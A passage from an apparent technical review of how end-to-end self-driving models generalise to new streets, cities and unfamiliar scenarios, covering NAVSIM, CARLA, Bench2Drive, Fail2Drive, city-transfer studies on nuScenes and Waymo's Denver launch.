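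Despite the tenfold increase in collisions, this experiment is weaker evidence than the one on NAVSIM, because each version was tested on different scenes. SparseDrive's score for detecting objects such as cars also fell, from 41.8 to 32.8. Remembering a street shouldn't help much with detecting traffic that has since changed, so the new split was probably harder, or its training data less useful, for reasons besides the unfamiliar streets. Those reasons may explain some of the additional collisions.

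### Why the two Pittsburgh tests may disagree

Poh and colleagues repeated the Pittsburgh test with different models and only on recorded scenes. They removed Pittsburgh from the original training set, then tested the models on the city's scenes from v1 and on the recorded first-stage scenes from v2.

| Model | v1, trained with Pittsburgh | v1, without | v2 recorded scenes, trained with Pittsburgh | v2 recorded scenes, without |
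|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionDrive | 85.8 | 75.0 | 68.3 | 48.9 |
| LTF | 79.4 | 68.8 | 62.3 | 46.4 |
| Ego-MLP | 55.4 | 52.1 | 38.1 | 35.2 |

On v1, the two models with sensors lost almost 11 points in Pittsburgh and less than one point in the other cities. Some of the Pittsburgh loss may come from the unfamiliar style of its roads rather than from a lack of memorized streets, because the models were trained on no data from the city. Even so, their loss contrasts sharply with DrivoR's gain of 3.7 points.

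The most obvious difference is that Löwens and colleagues' score includes the artificial images, in which a model might recognise a street less easily. Image quality is unlikely to be the problem, because Cao and colleagues found that LTF lost only 1.3 points when artificial images replaced recorded ones from the same position, and another 17 when the position changed.

A large loss on the recorded scenes would also be hard to miss in the combined score, which multiplies the scores from the recorded and artificial scenes. LTF's score on the recorded v2 scenes fell by 26% without Pittsburgh. If DrivoR's had fallen by as much and its score on the artificial scenes had stayed the same, its combined score would have dropped from 39 to about 29. Either DrivoR lost much less than LTF on the recorded scenes, or it improved considerably on the artificial ones. Löwens and colleagues don't give separate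 scores for the two stages in this test.

DrivoR may memorise less than the other models. It had the smallest drop of the three on the geographic split, and its developers adapted an existing image network by training only a small set of additional weights, which might limit how much it can memorise about particular streets. But DrivoR still showed an advantage on familiar streets in Pittsburgh. In the comparison on unseen scenes, the version trained on the original split led by 9.1 points where a training drive had passed and by 1.4 where none had.

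The scoring and the training data differed too. Löwens and colleagues used traffic that reacts to the car, whereas Poh and colleagues replayed the recorded traffic. After removing Pittsburgh, Löwens and colleagues kept about 80% of the training data, while Poh and colleagues kept 91% (77,269 of 85,109 scenes), so the two groups must have started from different data or removed different amounts. The DrivoR that Löwens and colleagues trained for v2 scored 46.7 on the full test, compared with 54.5 for the version on the public leaderboard.

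Chance could account for part of the disagreement. The Pittsburgh part of the v2 test has only 174 recorded scenes, from 19 drives. Results also change when the same model is retrained. On v1, LTF lost between 5.4 and 14.8 points in Pittsburgh, depending on which training runs Poh and colleagues compared. DrivoR's true result could therefore be a moderate loss despite its measured gain of 3.7 points, though probably not a loss as large as DiffusionDrive's 19 points.

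The two conclusions can also both be true. Löwens and colleagues argue that memory isn't the main reason for DrivoR's high score, and DrivoR's 89.7 after training on the geographic split supports them. Poh and colleagues argue that memory inflates the score. A few points matter when researchers compare models, because three of the leading models that Löwens and colleagues list are within 0.3 points of each other on v1. The four models that Poh and colleagues tested stayed in the same order, but DiffusionDrive's lead over LTF shrank from 6.4 to 4.2 points, and DrivoR's lead over DiffusionDrive grew from 5.7 to 8.3.

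A geographic split would not remove the weakness that the memory experiment exposed. On a new street, a model can still score well by combining the road layout from its camera images with the car's initial motion, while making little use of information about the traffic.

To settle the Pittsburgh question, someone would have to train DrivoR several times with and without the city and report its scores on recorded and artificial scenes separately. Neither group has done this. Poh and colleagues did not test any model on the artificial scenes, so it is still unknown whether remembering places raises scores there. A full geographic test set for v2 would also need new artificial scenes, and each reconstruction takes one to two hours of computing.

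## Changing the situation on a simulated road

Even with a geographic split, the situations on the test streets may be familiar. If every construction site in the training data has a warning sign and a row of cones, a model can learn to swerve when it detects cones. It will also do well at construction sites on new streets, as long as they have cones. To find out whether it would avoid some other obstacle, researchers have to change the situation, whether or not they also change the street. This is easiest in a simulator, where they can add an obstacle to a road, remove it, and repeat the drive.

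### CARLA and Bench2Drive

Most researchers who test end-to-end models in closed loop use CARLA, an open driving simulator. It generates camera images and lidar data, moves the car according to the model's plan, and controls the other road users. *Benchmarking Autonomous Driving Planners Across Leaderboards* (Atasever, Reina Corona and colleagues, 2025) describes the two tracks of CARLA's official competition. The car has only its sensors in one track and also has an HD map in the other. CARLA's towns have scripted scenarios, such as a parked car pulling out in front of the test car.

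*Bench2Drive* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2024) used these scenarios to build the now-standard CARLA benchmark. It has 220 routes, five for each of 44 scenario types. Each route is only about 150 m long and contains one scenario, so the cause of a failure is usually clear.

The training data covers the same 44 types because the training drives and the test routes both draw on the small set of scenarios and objects that comes with CARLA. Most of these models learn by imitation, which requires thousands of examples of good driving. Researchers get these examples from an expert program such as PDM-Lite, which reads the exact positions of all road users from the simulator and follows hand-written rules. The model then learns to drive the same way, usually from sensor data.

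Bench2Drive's test towns also appear in the models' training data, so Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024) call it a "training" benchmark in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*. DrivoR scored just as well when two of those towns were left out of its training data, but that experiment didn't include new types of scenario.

A model can get a moderate score on Bench2Drive without detecting anything. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) tested a car that ignores its sensors, drives at a constant 5 m/s and steers towards the next point on the route. It scored 48.57 on a widely used subset of ten routes, compared with 53.42 for UniAD, a well-known end-to-end model. Part of UniAD's score came from the benchmark's controller, which often replaced the model's steering with its own. When the researchers stopped the controller from doing this,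 UniAD's score fell to 19.76, while VAD's, another well-known model, hardly changed.

### Driving score and success rate

The 48.57 is a driving score, which is the percentage of the route completed multiplied by a penalty factor. The factor starts at 1 and shrinks with every infraction. Zimmerlin and colleagues list multipliers of 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.6 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object and 0.7 for running a red light. A car that completes its route but hits a vehicle and runs a red light therefore scores 100 × 0.6 × 0.7, or 42.

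On long routes, this formula can give a car a higher score for stopping early. Zimmerlin and colleagues tested their model TransFuser++ on routes averaging 12 km, where it scored 0.96 because the penalties multiplied. When they programmed it to stop after about 1.5 km, it scored 5.10. Short routes largely avoid this problem.

The success rate is the share of routes that a car completes without an infraction. It treats a scratched bumper and a dead pedestrian as equally bad, whereas the driving score distinguishes between them but gives partial credit for drives that end in a crash. Researchers sometimes combine the two as a harmonic mean:

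HM = 2 × DS × SR / (DS + SR)

The harmonic mean of a driving score (DS) of 75.4 and a success rate (SR) of 61.1% is 67.5, slightly below the ordinary average of 68.25. The harmonic mean is closer to the lower of the two numbers and is 0 if either is 0.

### One hundred pairs of routes

In April 2026 a team from Tübingen published *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026), a benchmark designed to test models on situations missing from CARLA's standard scenarios. Its 200 routes, 219 m long on average, form 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair use the same stretch of road, starting points and traffic. One has an ordinary CARLA scenario, or in some cases none, and the other has one deliberate change.

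The changes fall into 17 new scenario classes. In one, a deer or a crocodile crosses the road where the ordinary route has a pedestrian. In another, the car ahead brakes hard but its brake lights stay off. Others include cars parked at odd angles, stop signs partly covered by snow or stickers, and construction sites without their usual warning sign.

The pairs separate the effect of the change from everything else that makes a route hard. Orion, which uses a language model to help plan its path, has a driving score of 77.8 on Bench2Drive and 51.2 on Fail2Drive's changed routes. It scored 53.0 on the ordinary routes in the same places, so the changes account for less than two points of a drop that would otherwise look like a serious failure to generalise.

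All the routes are in Town13, a map of about 100 km² with residential, industrial and rural areas. Some of the models had trained on this town. Almost 40% of PlanT 2.0's original training data came from it, and the model's score on long Town13 routes fell by more than half when its developers left the town out of training. Any advantage from having trained on the road applies to both routes in a pair, so the comparison is still valid.

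### Results for seven models

Gerstenecker and colleagues tested seven learned models, with three runs per route. TransFuser++ uses a front camera and lidar, while SimLingo is a vision-language model with only a front camera. PlanT 2.0 gets the exact positions of nearby objects from the simulator, so perception errors can't cause its failures. The last row of the table shows results for a version of PDM-Lite that the team extended for the benchmark.

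| Model | Success rate: ordinary routes | changed routes | Relative fall | Harmonic mean: ordinary | changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | 39.1% | 31.4% | 19.7% | 30.3 | 27.5 |
| UniAD | 36.3% | 27.6% | 24.0% | 41.2 | 33.9 |
| Orion | 52.0% | 46.0% | 11.5% | 52.5 | 48.5 |
| HiP-AD | 70.7% | 56.7% | 19.8% | 72.4 | 61.5 |
| SimLingo | 79.3% | 55.0% | 30.6% | 80.9 | 62.2 |
| TransFuser++ | 78.5% | 61.1% | 22.2% | 80.8 | 67.5 |
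| PlanT 2.0 | 85.0% | 58.0% | 31.8% | 86.4 | 64.8 |
| Extended PDM-Lite | 97.0% | 95.3% | 1.8% | 96.3 | 94.6 |

The seven learned models' success rates fell by an average of 22.8% in relative terms, or about 15 percentage points. PlanT 2.0 failed on 15% of the ordinary routes and 42% of the changed ones.

PlanT 2.0 was the best learned model on the ordinary routes, but TransFuser++ overtook it on the changed ones, so perfect information about object positions evidently wasn't enough. SimLingo's 30.6% fall also suggests that training a model on large amounts of text and images before it learns to drive does not by itself solve the problem.

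A small fall can simply mean that a model was already doing badly. TCP, an older model with one camera, lost less than 1% of its driving score, but that score was only 24.7 on the ordinary routes. (Its success rate there was higher than its driving score, which would be impossible if every penalty counted as a failure. The driving score probably includes a penalty for slow driving that the success rate ignores.)

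### Which changes caused the failures

The 17 classes fall into four groups. For the four strongest models, the harmonic mean changed as follows:

| What was new | HiP-AD | SimLingo | TransFuser++ | PlanT 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects the car should ignore | +4% | −6% | −2% | −14% |
| An unfamiliar reason to brake | −6% | −9% | −8% | −6% |
| An unfamiliar obstacle to drive around | −27% | −32% | −31% | −44% |
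| A situation that calls for unfamiliar behaviour | −47% | −64% | −44% | −60% |

The models did fairly well when they had to brake for something unfamiliar. TransFuser++ and HiP-AD reacted correctly more often to animals with long, human-like legs, such as deer, than to pigs and crocodiles. Some of the recorded failures were harmless. SimLingo still recognised stop signs that were partly covered, but its stop-sign infractions rose from 6% to 33% of runs because it stopped too far from the line, which CARLA counts as an infraction.

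Driving around an unfamiliar obstacle was much harder. When the researchers blocked the lane with objects that CARLA doesn't normally use as obstacles, all four models had harmonic means between 11 and 23. In one example, TransFuser++ did not detect an obstacle that was clearly visible in its lidar data. When the main warning sign was missing from a construction site, TransFuser++ fell from 33 to 0, while SimLingo fell only from 76 to 56. PlanT 2.0 fell from 100 to 0 when the cones were missing but the sign was there.

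These construction tests are the clearest evidence in the benchmark, because both routes in a pair require the same manoeuvre and only the cues differ. The large falls in the last row of the table are harder to interpret. In three of the four classes in that group, the ordinary route has no scenario, so the test compares following a clear road with dealing with a hazard. Some of the fall would probably remain even if the hazard were familiar.

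### A blocked road and a printed wall

One of these classes blocks the whole road with trucks, vans or hay bales. The car has to stop and wait 60 seconds for the simulator to remove the obstacle. CARLA's standard scenarios contain only obstacles that a car can get past, so the models had learned to drive around obstacles but not to wait for one to go away.

PlanT 2.0's harmonic mean fell by 69.5%, although it received the position of every truck. TransFuser++ did best, with a fall of 26.7%, but it still did not stop reliably. In one run it correctly detected a vehicle across the road, planned to continue at full speed, and hit it. The failure was in planning, so better object detection would not have prevented that crash.

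The other class puts a large wall across the road, and again the car must wait 60 seconds. In four of the five cases, the wall carries a full-size picture of a road. All four models scored a harmonic mean of around 100 on the ordinary routes and 0 with the wall. In one run, SimLingo planned a path along the pictured road and identified a vehicle in the picture. In another, it recognised that something was in the way, tried to change lanes, and hit the wall.

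The picture on the wall can't fully explain the failures. The fifth wall shows only bricks, and the models failed there too, since a harmonic mean of 0 means that no run succeeded. TransFuser++ should also have been harder to fool than a camera-only model, because its lidar measures the distance to the wall regardless of what is printed on it. The likelier cause, as on the blocked road, is that nothing in training had required the car to stop and wait for an obstacle to disappear. The score of 0 somewhat overstates how badly the models drove, because a car can fail every run and still have a driving score well above zero.

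### What the rule-based expert's result means

Gerstenecker and colleagues extended PDM-Lite's hand-written rules to cover their new scenarios, so the fact that the extended version lost only 1.8% of its success rate on the changed routes doesn't support the conclusion that such rules generalise better than learned models. Even the original PDM-Lite treats some of CARLA's standard scenarios specially. If a scenario requires the car to leave its lane, the program shifts that stretch of the planned path sideways in advance.

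The team uses the extended expert to check that a new scenario has a solution before testing other models on it. The expert's 95.3% result shows that nearly all the changed routes can be driven, so impossible tasks don't explain the learned models' failures. But the expert reads exact positions from the simulator, so its success doesn't prove that a car with a single camera could drive every route. Comparing rules with learning would require running the original PDM-Lite on the new scenarios, and the published results don't include that test.

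### Shortcuts that PlanT 2.0 learned

The same three researchers had already looked for the causes of such failures. In *PlanT 2.0*, Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) built a planner that takes a list of objects and a simple map of the road layout instead of camera images. This made it easy to move or delete one object and see how the planned path changed.

They began with a construction site in the car's lane, which the model drove around correctly. When they moved the site to the opposite lane or the side of the road, the model still planned to swerve. When they left the warning sign but deleted the cones behind it, the model planned to drive straight into the sign. It had learned to swerve for cones, wherever they were, rather than to check whether its own lane was free. Fail2Drive later confirmed this in closed-loop driving, where PlanT 2.0 swerved widely around a mailbox that wasn't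 in its way, probably because the mailbox stood where a cone might.

Another shortcut came from how the expert, PDM-Lite, passes obstacles. It starts to pull out only when the oncoming lane is clear, so in the training data a car that has already turned outwards nearly always has a clear road. The researchers rotated the simulated car by hand with traffic oncoming. At about 10 to 15 degrees, the planned speed jumped to normal, as if the other lane were empty.

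The expert also changes lanes in almost the same way each time. When the researchers moved the car closer to an obstacle than it would be in training, the model didn't plan the steeper path it needed, and its planned path ran into the obstacle.

Some scenarios are recognisable before they begin. In one, a parked car pulls out in front of the test car, and the arrangement of parked cars is unique to that scenario. PlanT 2.0 learned to brake before the parked car moved. But CARLA uses the test car's speed to set when the parked car pulls out, so braking early delays that moment. The test car then gets closer to the still-parked car than it ever did in training. At distances below 6 m, the model plans to drive on at 36 km/h, and the two cars collide.

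PlanT 2.0 scored 92.4 on Bench2Drive despite these shortcuts. When the researchers removed the map of the road layout, it scored 93.3, a difference well within the variation between training runs. They suspect that many of the scenarios can be solved without knowing much about the surroundings.

The researchers recommend more varied obstacles and less uniform expert driving in the training data. Labelling errors may also encourage shortcuts. *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) reports that parked cars in Bench2Drive's training data have no labels in most towns, which could lead a model to treat parked and moving cars differently for the wrong reasons.

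Testing PlanT 2.0 in a new town would have revealed few of these shortcuts, since the cones and the expert's habits would have been the same there. A held-out route shows whether a model relies on having memorized a place, but a model that passes can still fail on a road it was trained on when a construction crew sets up the site differently.

### From the simulator to real roads

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their conclusions from Fail2Drive to controlled tests in simulation, and do not claim that the results carry over to real cars. CARLA's images are only roughly realistic. They argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary for robustness on real roads, but not sufficient. Whether it is necessary is debatable. The models failed largely because CARLA's training data is so uniform, and a company with recordings of thousands of different construction sites may have less of this problem,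 or none.

*PlanT 2.0* adds that some of the failures may be specific to CARLA's scenarios or to PDM-Lite, but says most of its findings should apply to models that use sensors in CARLA, because those models learn from the same kind of data. The construction-site results for TransFuser++ support this.

The average fall of 22.8% also depends on which situations the designers chose. It would have been smaller with more irrelevant objects and fewer blocked roads, so it isn't an estimate of how often a car would fail in traffic. PlanT 2.0's fall may be large partly because its developers designed the test and already knew the model depended on cones.

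Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its routes, scenarios or objects, but all of them are public, so the test remains held out only if developers follow the rules. The benchmark also covers only 17 kinds of surprise, and Gerstenecker and colleagues acknowledge that no amount of testing can cover every rare situation.

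## Training in some cities and testing in another

Fail2Drive changes the situation on the same road, while other researchers test in a town or city that is missing from the training data. The test is called zero-shot if the model has no training data from the new place. A held-out city rules out location memorisation more firmly than a split within one city, because no training drive comes close to a test street. But a new city may also have different lane markings and driving habits, and traffic on the other side of the road, so a lower score doesn't show which difference caused it.

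### Two CARLA towns for training, two for testing

The first version of the CARLA simulator, from 2017, had two towns. Its developers trained driving models in one and tested them in the other. CARLA now has more towns. In *Dreaming Across Towns*, Khanzada and Kwon (2026) trained models in Towns 05 and 06 and tested them in Towns 03 and 04.

The models learn by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward, instead of copying an expert. Their training method is based on an existing one, DreamerV3. They learn to predict how each action will change the reward and the view from the car's single front camera, then practise driving inside these predictions.

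Khanzada and Kwon kept the weather clear and left out all other traffic to concentrate on road layout. Each town had six fixed routes. An attempt succeeded if the car came within 2 m of the goal, and it ended early if the car crashed, stayed off the road for one second or stayed in the wrong lane for three seconds. They saved several versions of each model during training and chose which one to test using only results from the training towns.

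They compared four ways of training. The first was the standard method, and the second added random changes to the brightness, contrast and sharpness of the training images. The third trained a second network to predict which training town the car was in from the model's internal features, and rewarded the model for making this prediction difficult. The fourth, their own, combined a similar reward with the task of predicting what future camera images would contain.

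| Training method | Success in Town 03 | Success in Town 04 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.3% | 33.4% |
| Altered images | 29.5% | 80.0% |
| Town identity suppressed | 28.3% | 82.5% |
| Suppression plus prediction of image content | 36.6% | 85.6% |

Each figure is an average over five training runs, with 60 attempts per town in each run. The new method did best in both towns, beating the next-best method by 7.1 and 3.1 percentage points. The choice of town mattered far more than the choice of method, since the same models succeeded more than twice as often in Town 04 as in Town 03. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a model "works in unseen towns" unless they know which towns were tested.

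The results also don't show the size of the generalisation gap, because Khanzada and Kwon report no success rates for the training towns. A model that succeeds 36.6% of the time in Town 03 may have succeeded 95% of the time in Town 05, or only 40%.

Altering the images raised success by 24 points in Town 03 and 47 in Town 04, even though it added no new road layouts. The standard model may have depended on how the training towns looked, or it may not have learned to drive well anywhere. If the first explanation is right, keeping the weather constant did not isolate the effect of layout, because the towns also differ in appearance.

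An average over six routes can hide large differences between them. In Town 03, the model trained on altered images succeeded in 98% and 74% of attempts on two routes and never on the other four. The new method's main advantage was that it had some success on every route, completing at least 23% of attempts on each. Khanzada and Kwon's confidence intervals account for variation between training runs, but not for how the results might differ on another six routes.

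Some failures may not be driving errors, because the car gets no instruction on whether to turn or go straight at a junction. Only the scoring program has the intended path. A model that always goes straight would fail every route with a turn, however well it kept to its lane. Khanzada and Kwon acknowledge that the right manoeuvre can be ambiguous at junctions.

A low collision rate alone doesn't show that one of these models drives well. When Khanzada and Kwon used their form of suppression without the prediction task, the car drove at about 1 km/h, never reached a goal, and had no collisions in Town 03.

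### SparseDrive from Boston to Singapore

With recorded driving, researchers can test a model in a real city that was left out of its training. In *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2026) trained SparseDrive only on the Boston part of nuScenes, which makes up 55.8% of the training set. They tested it in three districts of Singapore, first unchanged and then with a method that adjusts the model during the test. Path error is the average distance between the model's planned path and the human driver's path over the next three seconds.

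| Place | Path error | with adaptation | Collision rate | with adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 0.61 m | – | 0.01% | – |
| One-North | 1.06 m | 0.90 m | 0.45% | 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m | 0.98 m | 0.10% | 0.06% |
| Holland Village | 1.32 m | 1.25 m | 0.51% | 0.47% |

The path error was between 1.7 and 2.2 times as high in Singapore as in Boston. Fang and colleagues did not train a second model on Singapore to see how well SparseDrive can do there, so Holland Village may just be a harder place to predict a driver's path. The Boston error may also be misleadingly low, because they describe no geographic split within Boston and the usual nuScenes split tests mostly on streets from the training data.

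The collision rates differ more, with a rate about 50 times as high in Holland Village as in Boston, but they are based on very few collisions. The whole nuScenes validation set has only about 6,000 samples from both cities, so Boston's rate of 0.01% means almost no collisions, and one more or one fewer would change the ratio greatly.

Such collision rates can be unstable. In another experiment, Fang and colleagues tested the Boston-trained model on Singapore scenes in which road users interact closely, which make up less than 5% of the test data there. The collision rate was 1.15% on the original images, 0.51% with thick artificial fog and 0.19% with altered brightness. Fog is unlikely to have made the planner safer, so differences of this size in a small set of scenes are probably due to chance.

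A higher path error also doesn't necessarily mean worse driving. If a plan has the right shape but is 1 km/h too fast, the car is 0.28 m ahead of the human driver after one second, 0.56 m after two and 0.83 m after three, an average of 0.56 m. The increases in the table range from 0.45 to 0.71 m. An additional error of 1 or 2 km/h in predicting the local driver's speed would be enough to produce them, even if the model handled every street layout perfectly.

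### Adjusting the model during the drive

The adaptation method removed between 10% and 36% of the increase in path error. It keeps adjusting 7,680 of SparseDrive's 86 million weights as a recording plays, using two signals. The first favours adjustments that make the model more certain about the objects it detects, whether or not it is right. The second is the difference between the car's actual current position and the position the model predicts when run again on the previous images. The method keeps an adjustment only if this difference shrinks, and it restores the original weights at the start of each recording.

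The model never receives the human driver's future path, but the actual positions come from a person driving in Singapore, so the adapted model receives a little local driving data. A car driving itself would not have this data from a human driver. Its position would follow largely from its own plan, so if it planned to drift out of its lane and then did so, the prediction would look correct.

Fang and colleagues also tested the method in closed loop, on ten Bench2Drive routes. It raised the driving score of all five models they tried, although where they had several settings, they reported the best one. They made the routes harder by adding artificial noise to the camera images, not by using an unfamiliar town, so the experiment doesn't show that a car driving itself could adapt to a new city.

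### RoCA's three levels of local data

*RoCA* (Yasarla, Han and colleagues, 2025) tested transfer between the same two cities in both directions. It also varied how much data from the test city the model received, which makes the results easier to interpret.

RoCA is an addition to an ordinary planner. It holds 7,168 learned examples of driving situations, each paired with a path taken from human driving. For a new scene, it compares the planner's internal summary with these examples and uses the paths of the most similar ones to predict a path. It also estimates how uncertain that prediction is, using a statistical method called a Gaussian process for both steps. During training, the planner learns to match both these predictions and the human paths. The planner can then drive without RoCA, so the extra training doesn't slow it down.

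The table gives the results for a small version of SparseDrive, as path error and collision rate.

| Training | Data from the test city | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 0.904 m, 0.174% | 1.014 m, 0.241% |
| With RoCA | None | 0.791 m, 0.154% | 0.886 m, 0.156% |
| With RoCA | Images | 0.711 m, 0.132% | 0.688 m, 0.115% |
| Ordinary | Images and human paths | 0.544 m, 0.114% | 0.671 m, 0.122% |
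| With RoCA | Images and human paths | 0.492 m, 0.096% | 0.511 m, 0.104% |

Only the first two rows are zero-shot results, meaning the model had no data from the test city. RoCA reduced the path error in those rows by about an eighth in both directions, so better training can help even without local data. The reduction was about a third of what ordinary training on local human driving achieved.

The fourth row comes close to the control that is missing from the Boston-only experiment. After further training on Singapore driving, the ordinary model's path error there was only 0.544 m, so Singapore is not inherently too hard for SparseDrive. (The 0.904 m is lower than Fang and colleagues' results for the three districts without adaptation, but the two groups may not have used the same evaluation procedure.)

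However, this result doesn't separate learning about Singapore in general from learning particular Singapore streets. Yasarla and colleagues used the usual nuScenes split, so further training on Singapore data probably included the test streets. Even the model that received only images may have benefited from having trained on pictures of those streets.

With only a random 5% of the Singapore training samples, ordinary training lowered the path error from 0.904 to 0.891 m, while training with RoCA lowered it to 0.707 m. Using RoCA to select the 5% with the highest uncertainty instead lowered the error to 0.673 m. This could save a developer a lot of labelling, but recording only a twentieth of a city might not be enough, because random samples come from all over the recorded area.

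### Singapore's streets with Boston's appearance

*CityGen* (Qian, Yang and colleagues, 2026) introduces CityTransfer-Bench, a benchmark for testing models in Boston after training them on the Singapore part of nuScenes. It covers object detection, segmentation (dividing an overhead view into categories such as road) and planning with UniAD. The paper compares training on Singapore alone with training on both cities.

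An image generator called CityGen creates artificial training images to improve transfer from Singapore to Boston. It starts from the lanes in a Singapore HD map and the boxes around the road users in a Singapore scene. A separate model describes Boston's appearance from unlabelled video. CityGen then generates camera images with Singapore's layout and Boston's appearance, and the models being tested train on these before training on real Singapore images.

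| Training data | Detection (mAP) | Segmentation (IoU, %) | Path error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cities | 16.5 | 76.0 | 0.871 m | 0.373% |
| Singapore only | 10.2 | 43.5 | 1.045 m | 0.442% |
| Singapore and CityGen images | 13.1 | 50.8 | 0.984 m | 0.350% |

Without Boston data, segmentation scores fell by 43% and detection scores by 38%, while the planner's path error rose by 20%. As in the experiments on separate nuScenes streets, planning degraded less than mapping by these measures.

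The loss reflects less training data and unfamiliar streets as well as an unfamiliar city. The models trained on both cities had 28,130 training samples, compared with 12,435 for those trained only on Singapore, and the extra samples probably included many of the Boston test streets. A fairer comparison would use the same number of samples in both cases and keep the Boston test streets out of both training sets.

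CityGen was given video images of Boston, though no Boston map or human driving data, so its own results are not zero-shot. Qian and colleagues don't say whether the video showed the test streets or whether the image generator had been trained on Boston data.

Qian and colleagues' method can separate the effect of appearance from that of layout. The generated images keep Singapore's lanes and left-hand traffic, so the gains can't come from learning Boston's roads, unless the generator added some of them to the images. When they replaced the descriptions of Boston with descriptions of Singapore, the detection score fell from 13.1 to 11.2. Boston's appearance therefore accounts for about 1.8 points of the 2.9-point gain over training on real Singapore images alone. The rest probably comes from having more training images.

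CityGen recovered less than a quarter of the lost segmentation performance. Layout and familiarity with the streets may explain much of the remaining 25-point loss, but the generated images could also be a poor imitation of Boston.

The collision rates are again too erratic to rank the methods. CityGen's rate of 0.350% is lower than the 0.373% for the planner trained on Boston itself. When Qian and colleagues halved the real training data, the rate fell further, to 0.333%, while the path error rose from 0.984 to 1.116 m.

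### What each model received from the test city

None of the four studies reports giving a model a map of the test city, so they tested a harder problem than driving on roads that are new to the model but already mapped. The studies differ in the other data they used.

| Test | Images from the test city | Human driving from the test city |
|---|---|---|
| Khanzada and Kwon, all models | No | No |
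| Fang and colleagues, without adaptation | No | No |
| Fang and colleagues, with adaptation | Yes, during the test | Past positions during the test |
| Yasarla and colleagues, zero-shot | No | No |
| Yasarla and colleagues, adapted | Yes | In some versions |
| Qian and colleagues, Singapore only | No | No |
| Qian and colleagues, with CityGen | Yes | No |

### Separating a new street from a new city

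Separating the effect of a new city from that of new streets requires testing the same model on familiar streets, on new streets in the same city, and in another city. The near and far splits for map prediction come close to this, and scores fell at both steps. Planning has no equally clean series of tests. On the near split of nuScenes, with training data from both cities, SparseDrive's path error rose by 0.15 m, compared with 0.45 to 0.71 m in the Boston-only experiment. This suggests that a new city increases error more than new streets alone, but the Boston-only model also had little more than half the training data, and the two experiments used different test scenes.

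Boston and Singapore are an extreme pair because traffic drives on opposite sides of the road. In Boston a left turn crosses the oncoming lane, while in Singapore it stays close to the near kerb. A model trained only in Boston might plan the wide turn in Singapore and end up facing oncoming traffic. An open-loop test can easily miss this error, because each new sample starts with the car back in the correct lane and only about 11% of the nuScenes validation samples involve a turn. The NAVSIM tests that held out Pittsburgh avoid this complication, because the models had also trained on other American cities, but their results conflict.

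Poor visibility seems to affect planning differently from a change of city. Yasarla and colleagues trained SparseDrive on both cities and tested it on blurred images. Blur raised the path error from 0.65 to 0.73 m and the collision rate from 0.14% to 0.37%. The Boston-trained model had a higher path error in Singapore, 0.90 m, but a collision rate of only 0.17%. Blur makes other road users harder to detect, whereas a model in a new city may detect them well and still drive differently from the local driver. The measurements are rough, and path error was oddly lower in artificial low light than on clear images. Even so, the change of city looks more dangerous than blur when judged only by path error, and less dangerous when judged only by collisions.

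All the tests on recorded driving use nuScenes, so they provide little evidence about moving a model to a car with different cameras, or between cities more alike than Boston and Singapore. If a company expanded from Boston to another American city, its cars would still drive on the right and many of the signs would be the same, so its model might lose less accuracy than these experiments suggest, or more if the company also changed the car.

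## Waymo's entry into new cities

Waymo has opened its robotaxi service in 15 American metropolitan areas. Its staff map the streets and test the cars in each new city before anyone can order a ride there. A good record in a new city is therefore mainly evidence of how well Waymo prepares its cars for that city, not of how well they would drive there without preparation.

### Denver, from first map to first passengers

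Waymo's cars arrived in Denver in September 2025 with people driving them. Axios' *Waymo set for Denver launch in 2026* (2025) describes this stage as mapping streets and gathering data on driving patterns. In early December Waymo still had no date for the next stage, in which the car drives itself with a person at the wheel.

That stage had probably begun by January, when a Waymo car hit a parked pickup truck in a construction zone. The Colorado Sun (2026) found the crash in NHTSA's records. The person at the wheel had switched off autonomous driving and was moving the car closer to the kerb, so the crash is better evidence of when the stage began than of how well the software drives.

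Metzger's *We tried Denver's new Waymo self-driving taxis* reports that Waymo's staff later moved from the driver's seat to the passenger seat, and then out of the car. Waymo announced in *From the road* (July 8, 2026) that driverless trips would soon begin, at first for employees only. Westword reported that these trips would cover certain neighbourhoods, including RiNo, Baker and Cherry Creek. By mid-August a couple of dozen cars had been carrying employees for more than a month, and the cars often drove empty.

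Waymo began public rides in Denver on September 1, 2026, about a year after the first mapping drives. Axios' *Waymo officially launches in Denver on Tuesday* (2026) gives the initial service area as 60 square miles. Waymo had dozens of cars there and invited riders gradually from a waiting list. In mid-October it opened the service to everyone in San Antonio, San Diego and Tampa, but its announcement did not mention Denver.

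Waymo originally planned to open its Denver service to the public early in 2026. Westword notes that the company recalled about 3,800 vehicles twice in the meantime, but doesn't say the recalls caused the delay. Chris Bonelli, a Waymo product communications manager, told The Colorado Sun that the company must meet internal targets for safety and ride quality before it opens a city. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) mentions twelve acceptance criteria that the company applies before expanding into new areas. Waymo does not appear to have published Denver's results on any of them, so outsiders can't tell by what margin the cars passed.

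Colorado law would let Waymo drive anywhere in the state, so the company set the boundary of its service area itself. It left out the airport, the mountains and parts of the city. Waymo starts with about 50 square miles around downtown and adds more later, an approach Bonelli calls "land and expand."

### How much preparation a new city needs

The map gives the car more than a position and a set of lanes. In Verger's *How Waymo is teaching self-driving cars to deal with the chaos*, an article about parking lots, Waymo's staff explain that the map also includes a path to the destination and a fall-back route in case a stopped truck blocks the first one. Parking lots often lack stop signs where drivers ought to stop, so the map-makers can add "implied stops". The car may behave sensibly there because a person has already decided what it should do.

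It is harder to find out how much Waymo changes the driving software for each city. According to a spokesperson cited in Hindustan Times' *Waymo to roll out driverless vehicles in 4 new US cities*, preparations in Denver included mapping roads, training the driving system and building local teams. Waymo's launch announcement, *Welcoming our first riders in Denver, San Diego, and Tampa* (2026), mentions only "validating" the system on local streets.

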